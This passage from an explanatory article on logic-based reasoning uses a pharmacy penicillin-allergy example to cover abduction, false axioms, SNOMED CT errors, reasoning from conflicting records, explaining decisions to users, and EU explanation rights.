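NeurOWL proposes only general axioms, so it could not supply the missing information about Ben. A language model may have learned from its training text that pet cats are cats, but it has no comparable source for one customer's medical history.

Two pharmacies can have identical knowledge bases even if Ben has no allergy in one case and, in the other, had a severe reaction years ago that nobody recorded. A reasoner works only from the axioms, so it returns the same results in both cases, with the same counterexamples and hypotheses. Improving the explanation software cannot change this, because the difference between the two cases is not in its input.

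The system can distinguish a missing record from a recorded "no". If the pharmacy has entered Ben in the class PenicillinTolerant, which rules out an allergy, then hypotheses B and C contradict the knowledge base and abduction rejects them. The contrastive explanations of Koopmann and colleagues can still present such a hypothesis, together with the facts that contradict it. The pharmacist would then read that Ben's prescription would be contraindicated if he were allergic, but that his record lists him as tolerant. If the pharmacy has recorded nothing about an allergy, there is no such conflict to report.

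Yang and colleagues met the same limit when they built their tests. They needed false statements, but a statement that doesn't follow from SNOMED CT may still be true. So they had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review all 5,000 of their near misses. It classified 202 as true and 286 as uncertain. Its classifications can be wrong too, since it failed to confirm five of 50 statements that did follow from the original ontologies.

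Abduction can show people where to look. In an example from Koopmann, holes appear in a street near a canal. Abduction suggests that soluble rock under the street touches an unlined canal, whose water would dissolve it. Geologists can check this on site.

Hypotheses can also help people decide what to check first. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a diabetic patient has passed out and a monitor shows high blood glucose. Under the example's simplified rules, either an insulin overdose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, would explain a coma. Then a finger-stick test shows low glucose. Ketoacidosis explains the coma whichever reading is right, but an overdose explains it only if the monitor is right, so a cautious doctor investigates ketoacidosis first.

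For Ben, hypothesis B amounts to a question that the pharmacist can ask at the counter: has he ever reacted badly to penicillin?

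## When the knowledge base is wrong or contradicts itself

Suppose Ben answers that he had a rash after taking penicillin as a child. The pharmacist records the reaction, and the system derives from axiom 2 that Ben is allergic and raises an alert for p2. The conclusion is probably false, even though every step is valid.

### A rule that is usually wrong

Axiom 2 states that everyone with a recorded reaction to penicillin is allergic to it. About 6% of people in the UK have a penicillin allergy on their record. According to AWTTC's *History-based penicillin allergy de-labelling in adults* (2026), guidance for health professionals in Wales, more than 90% of them turn out not to be allergic when formally assessed. Many had their reaction in childhood or more than ten years ago and can't recall the details. Some entries were correct when recorded, but up to 80% of patients can lose their sensitivity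 after ten years, and axiom 2 doesn't account for time.

The ALABAMA trial recruited 823 patients from 51 general practices in England, and 92% of those tested for penicillin allergy were negative, according to The Independent's *Researchers find most people aren’t actually allergic to penicillin*. The share of real allergies may be somewhat higher among everyone labelled allergic, because such figures cover only people whom doctors were willing to test. *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy*, from the US public health agency CDC, advises against skin tests and test doses for people who had severe delayed reactions.

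The American figures also show how easily a false statement could get into a knowledge base. According to the CDC page, 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy and less than 1% "of those patients" were truly allergic, which would make 99 labels in 100 wrong. But Stone's *Removing Inaccurate Antibiotic Allergy Labels*, another CDC page, explains that the 1% is a share of the whole population, which makes about nine labels in ten wrong, as in Britain. An engineer who encoded the first page's claim in an ontology would add a false axiom, even though the source is reputable.

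Axiom 2 may be a reasonable precaution, because an unnecessary alert usually does less harm than a missed allergy, but it can steer patients to alternative antibiotics, which are often less effective. The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, whose trials unit coordinated ALABAMA, describes the case of Rosie, the mother of one of the lead authors. She got a rash while taking penicillin in 1956 and carried an allergy label, which may never have been accurate, for 65 years. She died at 91 of an infection that antibiotics couldn't control.

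If axiom 2 is a precaution, it should be worded as one. Stone notes that allergists call an untested reaction in a medical record an "allergy label". The pharmacy could say that anyone with a recorded reaction has an allergy label, and that a penicillin prescription for someone with a label needs review. The system would flag the same prescriptions, but every line of the proof would be true.

### Who notices the false premise

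A pharmacist who knows these figures can question the step in the proof that derives Anna's allergy from axioms 2 and 8, and so reject the alert. Someone who doesn't know them will probably accept that step, because "anyone with a recorded reaction to penicillin is allergic to it" sounds like common sense, and the proof can then give them a reason to believe the alert.

Even experts who doubt the premise may not act on that doubt. The interview study *Healthcare professionals’ experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice* found that GPs knew the risks of incorrect labels but rarely challenged them, because they saw doing so as a risk to patients and to their own professionalism. A proof that displays axiom 2 does not reduce the risks they see in challenging a label.

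The pharmacist also needs evidence that the derivation doesn't contain. The CDC suggests asking how long ago the reaction happened, what the symptoms were, whether the patient needed treatment, and whether they have taken a penicillin since. HasRecordedReaction(anna) contains none of this information. Anna remembers an upset stomach, the kind of intolerance the CDC lists among the causes of inaccurate labels. However, *Patients’ acceptance of a penicillin allergy de-labelling programme in primary care* notes that patients often don't recall the event, that GP records can be incomplete, and that most eligible patients are never offered a test because there is too little capacity.

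### False and missing links in SNOMED CT

Axiom 2 affects one kind of alert, but a mistake in a large ontology can spread to every class below it in the hierarchy. In 2011, Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider reported errors in the parts of SNOMED CT that cover common diagnoses. SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It did not classify heart attacks as ischaemic heart disease, which is heart disease caused by a poor blood supply.

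Most of the errors were systematic, and some came from the same anatomical scheme as the amputation error. In many cases the three could find the root cause only with a reasoner. They confirmed a suspected cause by changing it, reclassifying the ontology, and checking that the error disappeared without side effects. They thought description logic both contributed to the problem and helped solve it, because one false axiom produces many false conclusions, but correcting it usually removes them all. They also expected the objection that clinicians would ignore such oddities, and replied that software has to follow the definitions literally.

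SNOMED CT has changed a good deal since then, but errors remain. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured what they do to searches of patient records. A search for a diagnosis also returns patients with any diagnosis below it in the hierarchy, so a false link adds the wrong patients and a missing link loses the right ones. They took 48 false and 407 missing links that experts had confirmed and that were still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition. Then they ran searches on the records of about seven million Americans. Some of the largest effects were:

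| Error | Patients found | Patients found after correction |
|---|---|---|
| False link: every finding of thought content is a disturbance in content of thought | 212,681 | 8 |
| False link: every metabolic encephalopathy is a toxic metabolic encephalopathy | 192,904 | 68,056 |
| Missing link: osteoarthritis of the knee is an arthritis of the knee | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Missing link: a lesion of a joint is a finding of a lesion | 2,165 | 1,605,587 |

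The figure of 8 may be too low, because some of the removed patients could have had disturbed thoughts that a doctor recorded under the more general heading. Other errors have little effect. Adding one missing link about breast cancer brings in only 34 more patients, and 16 of the 48 false links concern diagnoses that nobody in the data had.

These are only the links that experts have had time to check. In an earlier search, a program proposed 3,228 missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 in a random sample of 100, which suggests that nearly 2,900 of the proposals were correct.

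Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) report a smaller, more recent audit in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*. They examined 58 classes for CT scans in the Canadian edition of SNOMED and found potential problems in 38, including missing and imprecise relationships but no false ones.

### When everything follows

A false axiom can go unnoticed until a fact turns up that contradicts its consequences. Suppose the pharmacy records that Anna tolerated a test dose of amoxicillin, and also has the rule that nobody is both allergic and tolerant:

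10. PenicillinTolerant(anna)
11. PenicillinAllergic ⊓ PenicillinTolerant ⊑ ⊥

Axioms 2 and 8 imply that Anna is allergic, but axioms 10 and 11 rule this out. The knowledge base therefore has no model, so it entails every statement, including Ibuprofen(ben), which means that Ben is an ibuprofen.

That conclusion has a justification, since the set {2, 8, 10, 11} entails it and no smaller subset does. None of the four axioms mentions Ben or ibuprofen, and the same four justify any other statement. The alert for p1 still has its old justification, but having one no longer distinguishes it from a nonsensical conclusion. The techniques for explaining missing entailments also fail, because every statement is entailed and there is no model to serve as a counterexample.

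The four axioms do explain one thing, which is why the knowledge base contradicts itself. An engineer who sees them knows where to look.

Contradictions also occur in knowledge bases that people use every day. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) reports several in UniProt, a large protein database. Its ontology allows at most one value for each of five properties, but 82 entries have two values for one of these properties, and 3,859 citations have two for the others.

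### Answering from repairs

Engineers can't always resolve a contradiction before somebody needs an answer. Researchers have therefore developed ways to reason from the parts of the knowledge base that are consistent. The usual approach keeps all the general axioms and gives up some facts. Write T for the general axioms and A for the facts. A repair is a set R of facts from A that meets two conditions:

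- T ∪ R has a model.
- Adding any other fact from A to R would leave no model.

To get a repair, software can remove at least one fact from each justification for the contradiction, and no more than necessary, as *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) points out. The pharmacy's contradiction has one justification, which contains the facts 8 and 10. Leaving Ben aside, this gives two repairs:

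- Repair A keeps the recorded reaction: {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}.
- Repair B keeps the test result: {4, 5, 6, 7, 10}.

Recording a fact in more than one source doesn't eliminate the repairs that contradict it. If the pharmacy imports the hospital's entry that Anna is allergic, repair A gains a fact, but repair B is still a repair because nothing can be added to it without causing a contradiction.

There are three common ways to answer a question from the repairs:

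- Brave: the conclusion follows from T and at least one repair.
- AR (for "ABox repair"): it follows from T and each repair.
- IAR (for "intersection of ABox repairs"): it follows from T and the facts that all repairs share.

Every IAR answer is also an AR answer, and every AR answer is also a brave answer. To see the difference between AR and IAR, suppose the pharmacy has two more rules:

12. HasRecordedReaction ⊑ HasTakenPenicillin. Anyone with a recorded reaction has taken penicillin.
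13. PenicillinTolerant ⊑ HasTakenPenicillin. Anyone known to tolerate penicillin has taken it.

| Conclusion | Repair A | Repair B | Shared facts {4, 5, 6, 7} | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 is a penicillin | follows | follows | follows | brave, AR and IAR |
| Anna has taken penicillin | follows from 8 | follows from 10 | does not follow | brave and AR |
| p1 is contraindicated | follows | does not follow | does not follow | brave only |

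Anna has taken penicillin whichever entry is wrong. IAR does not reach this conclusion because it discards both entries. By contrast, brave reasoning accepts both "Anna is allergic" and "Anna is tolerant", although no single repair supports both.

The brave approach is the careful choice for a safety alert, although *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) calls it "the most adventurous". Under it, the pharmacist gets a warning whenever some consistent reading of the records supports one. Under AR, the alert for p1 would disappear as soon as someone enters the test result. Adding a fact can therefore remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical description logic.

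The pharmacy may also know that one fact is more reliable than another. An allergist's test is better evidence than an old entry that lists no symptoms, so the software could prefer repair B. The alert would then not follow even under brave reasoning. The survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes several ways to rank repairs, but none makes the reasoning easy to compute.

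### Explaining an answer from conflicting facts

A derivation from one repair doesn't explain why an answer holds in every repair, or why it fails in some. In *Explaining Inconsistency-Tolerant Query Answering over Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué define what an explanation should contain in each case. They build explanations from "causes", which are minimal consistent sets of facts that entail the conclusion when combined with the general axioms.

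| What needs explaining | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is a brave answer | one cause | p1 is contraindicated: facts 4 to 8 |
| It is an AR answer | a minimal set of causes such that every repair contains at least one | Anna has taken penicillin: fact 8 or fact 10 |
| It is an IAR answer | a cause that belongs to every repair | d1 is a penicillin: fact 6 |
| It is not an AR answer | a minimal consistent set of facts that contradicts every cause | p1 is contraindicated: fact 10 |
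| It is not an IAR answer | a minimal set of facts, parts of which contradict each cause | Anna has taken penicillin: facts 8 and 10 |

Bienvenu and colleagues' program sorts answers into "possible" (brave only), "likely" (AR but not IAR) and "almost sure" (IAR). It then explains why each answer belongs in its category and not a higher one. For p1, the pharmacist would learn that the alert is "possible" because of facts 4 to 8, but ranks no higher because of the test result in fact 10. This is more useful than the alert alone because it includes the evidence against it.

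The number of explanations can grow quickly. In one example from Bienvenu and colleagues, the records list a person as a postdoc, as a professor of two different ranks and as a student's advisor, although nobody can be both a postdoc and a professor, or hold both ranks. The person also teaches three courses. Postdocs and professors all have PhDs, so in every repair the person has a PhD and teaches. That answer has 36 explanations, because each alternative in an explanation can cite any of the three courses. With n courses there are n² + n³ explanations, so ten courses produce 1,100 from just 14 facts. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore rank the explanations, with the option of putting those with the fewest alternatives first, and list which facts appear in all of them and which in only some.

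In DL-Lite, a family of lightweight logics for querying large databases, no minimal conflict involves more than two facts. In these logics, explaining why something is a brave or IAR answer takes polynomial time in the number of facts. Finding even one explanation for an AR answer is NP-hard, because the causes have to cover every repair and there may be exponentially many repairs. For AR answers, the program therefore uses a SAT solver, a general tool for checking whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold.

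Bienvenu and colleagues tested this on a benchmark with more than ten million facts about universities, adding conflicting facts until between 5% and 44% of all facts were in conflict. Explaining a single answer typically took less than 10 milliseconds and rarely more than a second. However, one AR answer had 4,210 explanations, and some explanations combined as many as 21 causes. Finding the smallest explanations could also be slow. For one query, it took around 50 minutes to find the smallest explanations of why answers were not IAR, whereas the program found arbitrary ones in under 10 milliseconds each, with at most two more facts.

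Conflicts also made the answers less certain. For the same query, the share of "almost sure" answers fell from 95% to 38% as the conflicts increased.

The experiments used artificial conflicts and measured time and size, not whether anyone understood the explanations. The speed may not carry over to the pharmacy example, because axiom 3 cannot be expressed in DL-Lite. Haak and colleagues note that even checking a brave answer in EL with ⊥ is NP-complete when the general axioms count towards the size of the problem.

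### When the rule is at fault

Bienvenu and colleagues assume that the general axioms are correct. This is often reasonable, because experts write and debug the axioms, while facts are far more numerous and change constantly. In the pharmacy, the assumption is wrong. Anna has a recorded reaction and she tolerated amoxicillin, so facts 8 and 10 are both true, yet every repair discards one of them.

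The explanations make this hard to notice because they list only facts. The pharmacist sees that two entries conflict but doesn't see axiom 2, without which they would be compatible, and may delete an accurate test result. Bienvenu and colleagues planned to add the general axioms to their explanations. Until software does so, the plain justification for the contradiction, {2, 8, 10, 11}, is more useful to an engineer.

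If the engineer rewrites axiom 2 so that a recorded reaction implies only an allergy label, the contradiction disappears and both facts can stay. But the error in the axiom was exposed only by a test result. For untested customers, the knowledge base remains consistent, and the old axiom 2 would keep producing valid proofs of allergies that most of them don't have.

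## When the system acts on what it has inferred

Proofs like these matter because people and software act on them. A proof of Contraindicated(p1) gives the pharmacist a reason to believe that p1 is contraindicated, but someone still has to decide whether to hold the prescription, fill it anyway or do something else.

### From a conclusion to an action

The conclusion that p1 is contraindicated may seem to settle the matter. But none of the pharmacy's axioms covers what staff or software should do about a contraindicated prescription. The computer could block the sale, show a warning that the pharmacist can dismiss, or send a message to the doctor. For the system to hold p1 by itself, it needs another axiom:

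14. Contraindicated ⊑ ToBeHeld. The pharmacy holds every contraindicated prescription.

ToBeHeld(p1) then follows from nine axioms, and its proof is one step longer than the proof of the alert. The new step is valid, but it doesn't show that holding p1 is a good idea, because axiom 14 leaves out the downsides of holding it.

Let q be the probability that Anna is really allergic, H the harm if she is allergic and takes the drug, and D the harm of holding the prescription, such as a delay or a less effective antibiotic. If nothing else matters, holding p1 is the better choice when

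q × H > D.

The knowledge base treats Anna's allergy as a fact, so q = 1, and the pharmacy should hold p1 whenever a reaction would be worse than the delay. But q is below 0.1 for a typical patient, according to the Welsh figures on false allergy records, so the pharmacy should hold p1 only if a reaction would be more than ten times as bad as the delay. A reaction could plausibly be that much worse if Anna has a mild infection and another antibiotic would work nearly as well, but it may not be if her infection is dangerous and penicillins are by far the best treatment.

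The formula also compares only two options. The pharmacist could instead ask Anna what her reaction was or call the doctor about a different antibiotic. Asking Anna takes a minute and may change q a great deal. Someone who asks why the pharmacy held p1 may accept that the drug carries a risk and still object that nobody tried either alternative.

An engineer could refine axiom 14, for instance by adding an exception for urgent infections. The system would then act more sensibly, but the axiom would contain only the conclusion somebody reached by weighing the harms. Like Clancey with the tetracycline rule, a doctor would be able to read the axiom but not to see why it was right.

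### Acting because no alert appeared

Before Ben mentioned his rash, the system had raised no alert for p2, and a busy pharmacist would probably have filled it. No derivation supported filling it, because the records did not establish whether p2 was contraindicated.

The pharmacist would have been following a rule such as "fill a prescription unless the system derives that it is contraindicated". An ordinary description-logic axiom can't express this rule, because axioms describe prescriptions and patients, whereas the rule depends on what the reasoner can derive. Under the reasoner's open-world assumption, a contraindication it can't derive may still exist, but the pharmacy in effect makes a closed-world assumption and acts as if there were none.

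An alert can be missing for quite different reasons:

- Someone has recorded that Ben tolerates penicillin.
- Nobody has ever asked Ben about allergies.
- Ben reported a reaction, but the entry is in another pharmacy's records.
- The reasoner ran out of time.

The screen looks the same in all four cases, so an explanation of why the pharmacy filled p2 has to identify which one occurred. The difference matters more for actions than for answers, because Ben may already have taken the drug by the time someone records his rash.

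The table lists what an explanation of each action needs besides a derivation.

| | Holding Anna's prescription | Filling Ben's prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | p1 is contraindicated | none |
| Goal or norm | hold whatever is contraindicated | fill whatever has no alert |
| Options rejected | filling it, asking Anna, requesting another antibiotic | asking Ben, waiting for his doctor to confirm |
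| Assumed by default | her infection can wait | the records list all his allergies and medicines |

Some of these entries could become axioms, and a derivation would then include them. The rejected options are harder to include, because a proof that p1 should be held would not mention the alternatives unless the system compared them.

### An agent that shares data by entailment

AI agents now face such decisions when they carry out tasks for people. A restaurant may ask for a phone number before it confirms a booking, and the agent has to share it, refuse or ask its user. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ARIEL that decides by inferring what follows from the user's earlier decisions.

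A language model first sorts types of data, senders, recipients and purposes into levels. Higher levels mean more sensitive data, less trusted recipients or weaker safeguards. The model takes the order from the user's past decisions where it can and otherwise from general social norms. When a new request R arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests R′ that differ from it in at most one respect. It writes R′ ≤ R if the new request is at least as risky as the earlier one, and applies two rules:

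- If the user refused R′ and R′ ≤ R, then refuse R.
- If the user allowed R′ and R ≤ R′, then allow R.

For example, a user who gave a bank their full social security number to open an account would also give it part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier decision settles the new request, ARIEL asks the user. This explicit policy for cases where the system reaches no conclusion is more cautious than that of the pharmacist who fills any prescription without an alert.

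Earlier decisions can also conflict. Suppose a delivery firm asks Anna's agent for her phone number (level 4). For earlier deliveries, Anna let the firm have her address (level 5) and told it that the parcel contained medicine (level 6), but she refused to share her shopping habits (level 2). Her two approvals concern more sensitive data than the phone number, so each implies that the agent may share it. Her refusal concerns less sensitive data, so it implies that the agent should refuse. ARIEL follows the majority, which is two to one for sharing. In a tie, it would ask Anna.

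The vote keeps a contradiction from implying every conclusion, but it gives a wrong disclosure the same weight as a wrong refusal. Anna can correct a refusal later, but she can't take back her phone number once it has been shared. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could instead ask the user whenever decisions conflict. This would resemble the AR approach to contradictory records, which accepts an answer only if it holds in every repair.

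Anna's decisions are also reasonable, since a courier needs her address but not her shopping habits. The conflict arises because ARIEL ranks data by sensitivity alone and treats permission to share something sensitive as permission to share everything less sensitive. That is a rule of thumb about people, so "entailment" here guarantees less than it does in description logic.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two surveys, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records, in which people had judged whether it was acceptable to share certain data. For each of 802 people, ARIEL received 60 judgements and had to predict ten more. The main result is a 40.6% reduction in error for GPT-5 on the student records. The F1 score for decisions to share rose from 74.4% to 84.8%, which reduced the gap to a perfect score from 25.6 to 15.2 points.

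However, ARIEL reached this score after leaving 1,417 of the 3,020 requests to the user, while the language model it beat left only 59. A fairer comparison uses only the requests that ARIEL decided. The table gives F1 scores for decisions to share. The language model saw the same 60 judgements but had to answer every request.

| Survey and model | Language model, all requests | Language model, requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL | Left to the user |
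|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student records, GPT-5 | 74.0% | 82.0% | 84.8% | 47% |
| Student records, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 44% |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 79.0% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 24% |
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 24% |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing which requests to answer. On those requests, the language model alone did nearly as well in the smart-home survey and somewhat worse on the student records. These are 2025 models, so the scores are dated. It is still valuable for an agent to know when to ask, but an agent that leaves nearly half of all requests to its user saves less work than the user may have hoped.

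ARIEL's other advantage is that it can explain its decisions. Anna could learn which earlier decisions counted for and against sharing her number, the result of the vote, and which levels the language model had placed each item on. She could then object that her address is a special case, or that a phone number belongs on a higher level. Flemings and colleagues have not yet built an interface for this or tested it with users.

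Such an account should distinguish the levels based on Anna's own decisions from those based on social norms, because ARIEL's mistakes most often involve the levels. Of 20 wrong decisions that Flemings and colleagues examined, ten came from a badly ordered scale and five from putting an item on the wrong level. In a typical case, "housemates" appeared only once in a user's history, so the model had little evidence of how far the user trusted them. The other five came from users contradicting themselves. One refused to share bank details for making transactions but accepted the same request with no stated purpose.

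### Explaining only what the user doesn't know

Anna doesn't need all the axioms behind a decision to hold prescription p1. She knows the prescription is for her and that she has reacted to penicillin, but she may not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Software can pick out that axiom if it has a description of what Anna believes.

Researchers in automated planning call this approach model reconciliation. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, state it in terms of two knowledge bases, K for the system and U for the user. If K entails a statement φ and U does not, an explanation is a set E of statements from K such that

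U, updated with E, entails φ.

If E contradicts some of the user's beliefs, the update also removes enough of those beliefs to restore consistency. When several explanations are possible, software can choose the one with the fewest statements, or the one with the fewest statements that are new to the user.

Suppose Anna accepts axioms 2 to 8 and knows that the pharmacy holds contraindicated prescriptions. The smallest explanation for ToBeHeld(p1) is then axiom 1, "every amoxicillin is a penicillin". A trainee who knows the drugs but hasn't seen Anna's record needs only axiom 8, and a customer who has never heard of the pharmacy's policy needs axiom 14. Abduction also looks for statements to add, but it adds suppositions, whereas these explanations add statements the system already treats as true.

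The statement φ can also be about a plan. In one of Vasileiou and colleagues' examples, the goal is that a generator has run, and the plan is to switch it on and then off. The user doesn't know that the generator can be switched off, so the plan makes no sense to them. The explanation consists of what switching off requires, what it achieves, and the fact that the two actions can't happen at once.

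Vasileiou and colleagues distinguish explaining that a plan works from explaining that it is the best one. A plan works if its steps are possible and lead to the goal. To show that it is the shortest, the system must also prove that no plan with fewer steps reaches the goal. This proof covers rejected options, which a derivation normally leaves out, but compares them only by number of steps. When plans involve continuous quantities such as fuel, finding the best one is often infeasible, so the method explains only that the plan works. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends model reconciliation to cases where the system has found that no plan exists but the user believes one does.

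One of the two strong assumptions behind model reconciliation is that the system knows the user's beliefs in advance, but the pharmacy has no record of what Anna believes about amoxicillin. If the system wrongly assumes that she knows axiom 1, it will leave out the one statement she needs. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) addresses the case where a robot doesn't know the human's model. In a pharmacy, the simplest solution is for the pharmacist to ask Anna what she believes.

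The other assumption is that the system's knowledge is correct and complete, so any disagreement must be the user's mistake. Anna believes she isn't allergic because her "reaction" was an upset stomach. She is probably right, but the method would treat her belief as an error and look for statements that make her give it up. A pharmacy would need reconciliation to work in both directions, so that Anna's account could correct axiom 8.

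Vasileiou and colleagues tested the approach with a delivery puzzle on a crowdsourcing platform. Participants planned a truck's route after reading that it used one gallon of fuel per mile, when the true figure was two, so their plans would have left the truck stranded. One group then got an explanation of the error in text and pictures, while a control group learned only which steps of their plan were wrong. In the group that got the explanation, 32 of 35 people corrected their plan, compared with 9 of 37 in the control group.

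This is a large effect, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers had given participants the false belief themselves, so they knew exactly what to correct. They also excluded people whose plans didn't reflect that belief, and they wrote the text by hand. Because the control group never learned the true fuel consumption, the experiment shows that people benefit from being told a fact they lack, but not whether that fact alone helps them more than a complete derivation that contains it.

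### Explanations when someone has to act

Participants could take their time with the puzzle. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) examines explanations for drivers who have only seconds to respond. The planned system would use description logic to recognise and explain dangerous situations, and automated planning to predict them early. The experiment tested only the idea, using spoken explanations written in advance rather than generated by the system.

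Twenty-three people in a driving simulator played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled that they had to take over. Each person experienced four versions, randomly combined with four hazards, such as a drunk driver or a truck with an unsecured load. An explanation might describe a red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds.

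| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Median rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | nothing | beep | 4 | 6.57 |
| Explanation | nothing | beep, then explanation | 3 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice | general warning | beep | 2 | 2.48 |
| Both | warning with explanation | beep | 1 | 5.35 |

Thirteen people liked the combination best, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. But the early warning seems to account for most of this difference. The combination did not rank significantly higher than the early warning alone, and an explanation after the beep did not rank significantly higher than the beep alone. People felt the least time pressure when the early warning came without an explanation. Eight said the combined message took too long or contained too much information, and one forgot to take over because the explanation distracted them.

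The researchers had planned for 48 participants but stopped early because of the pandemic, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone drove more safely. Still, the results suggest that an explanation of an action can come too late to be useful. Borgwardt likewise says that when a drone hands control to a human operator, the operator needs a short, timely warning. A pharmacist has more than 15 seconds, but an alert that appears while the doctor is still writing the prescription would leave more options than one that appears when Anna comes to collect it.

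Even when people have enough time, an explanation may lead them to follow advice they should reject. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 45 people who imagined having diabetes. A fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual, based on factors such as temperature, sleep and exercise. One group got rules, for example that the advice would have been different above a certain temperature. A second group got similar past cases, and a third got no explanation.

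The first experiment tested how well participants understood the system. After 18 practice cases, they saw 30 new ones and had to predict the advice and pick the factor that decided it. The group given rules picked the right factor significantly more often than the others, and felt they understood the system better than the group without explanations did. But they were not significantly better at predicting the advice, and how well participants thought they understood the system did not correlate significantly with how well they performed.

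In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time, and participants learned this from feedback during practice. They then decided on the dose themselves. Van der Waa and colleagues found that both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct, and that neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

The evidence is weaker for rules than for past cases. The difference between rules and no explanation only just reached significance (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one person in the rules group who followed the advice a third of the time. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves, and each rule gave only the threshold that decided the case, whereas a full derivation would contain more premises to question. Several participants felt the lack of a causal reason behind a rule, which Clancey and Swartout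 also found missing from rule traces.

The experiment suggests a risk with axiom 2 in the pharmacy. A pharmacist who sees a clear rule and a matching fact may feel they understand the alert and hold p1 without asking Anna anything. To test whether derivations have this effect, researchers would have to include conclusions that follow from false axioms and count how often people act on them.

### What European law requires

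In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right to an explanation in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

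The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company could meet the requirement by explaining how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

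A derivation contains much of what this ruling requires, since it identifies the facts about Anna that mattered and the rules the system applied to them. But the raw derivation is close to the step-by-step description that the Court considered inadequate. "You have a recorded reaction to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a penicillin" would probably serve Anna better than the six-step proof.

A single justification also can't show what would have changed the result, because the hospital's record may support the alert too. To answer Anna correctly, the software has to find a diagnosis, meaning a minimal set of entries whose removal would have prevented the alert. If the hospital's record does support the alert, the diagnosis consists of both entries.

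Anna might not be able to invoke the GDPR, because a pharmacist makes the final decision. But in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself where lenders rely heavily on it. A pharmacy whose staff always follow the alert could face the same argument.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements, even when a person makes the decision. The Act counts logic-based systems as AI if they infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. But the right covers only certain high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and the triage of emergency patients, and does not extend to pharmacy alerts.

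Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone the main rules for these high-risk uses, including the article that defines which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company might argue that no system legally counts as high-risk, so the right does not yet apply to any.

A derivation alone would not satisfy Article 86. If a logic-based system advises a recruiter to reject an applicant, the derivation can show which requirement the applicant failed to meet. The applicant is also entitled to know what part that advice played in the decision, but the derivation can't show whether the recruiter considered anything else.

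## Putting derivations into ordinary language

An explanation for Anna or for a rejected job applicant can't be in description logic, so somebody has to translate the derivation into ordinary language. Many knowledge bases are themselves translated into logic from written guidelines. The reasoner doesn't guarantee that either translation is accurate.

### Templates and controlled English

The oldest method replaces each logical symbol with a fixed phrase, much as MYCIN did with the functions in its rules. If ⊓ becomes "and", ∃r.C becomes "something that r some C" and ⊑ becomes "is a subclass of", axiom 3 reads "prescription and something that contains some penicillin and something that prescribed to some penicillin allergic is a subclass of contraindicated".

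A controlled English is easier to read. It restricts grammar and vocabulary so that each permitted sentence has exactly one translation into logic. An example is "Every prescription that contains a penicillin and is for a penicillin-allergic person is contraindicated." According to *OntoDoc* (2026), most methods for putting OWL ontologies into words use rules or controlled English and predate large language models.

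With either method, the same axiom always produces the same sentence, which includes all of the axiom's conditions. The derivation therefore supports everything in the English text, although readers may still misunderstand a phrase such as "contains only penicillins".

Templates often produce poor prose. *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (2026) gives an example from DeepOnto, an established template-based program, which described a class as "something that member of crystal that has some relational quality angle of misalignment". A language model given both this phrase and the formula began its version with "something that has some member that is a crystal". Templates also translate every step of a proof, so Anna would get all six, including those she doesn't need.

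### ProofTeller: language models explain finished proofs

Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025), in *ProofTeller*, tested whether language models can select what matters and say it clearly. A reasoner supplied each proof, so the models didn't have to deduce anything. They had three tasks:

1. Pick up to three steps that contribute most to the conclusion.
2. Summarise the proof.
3. Write a short message for a particular reader, ideally in 20 words or fewer.

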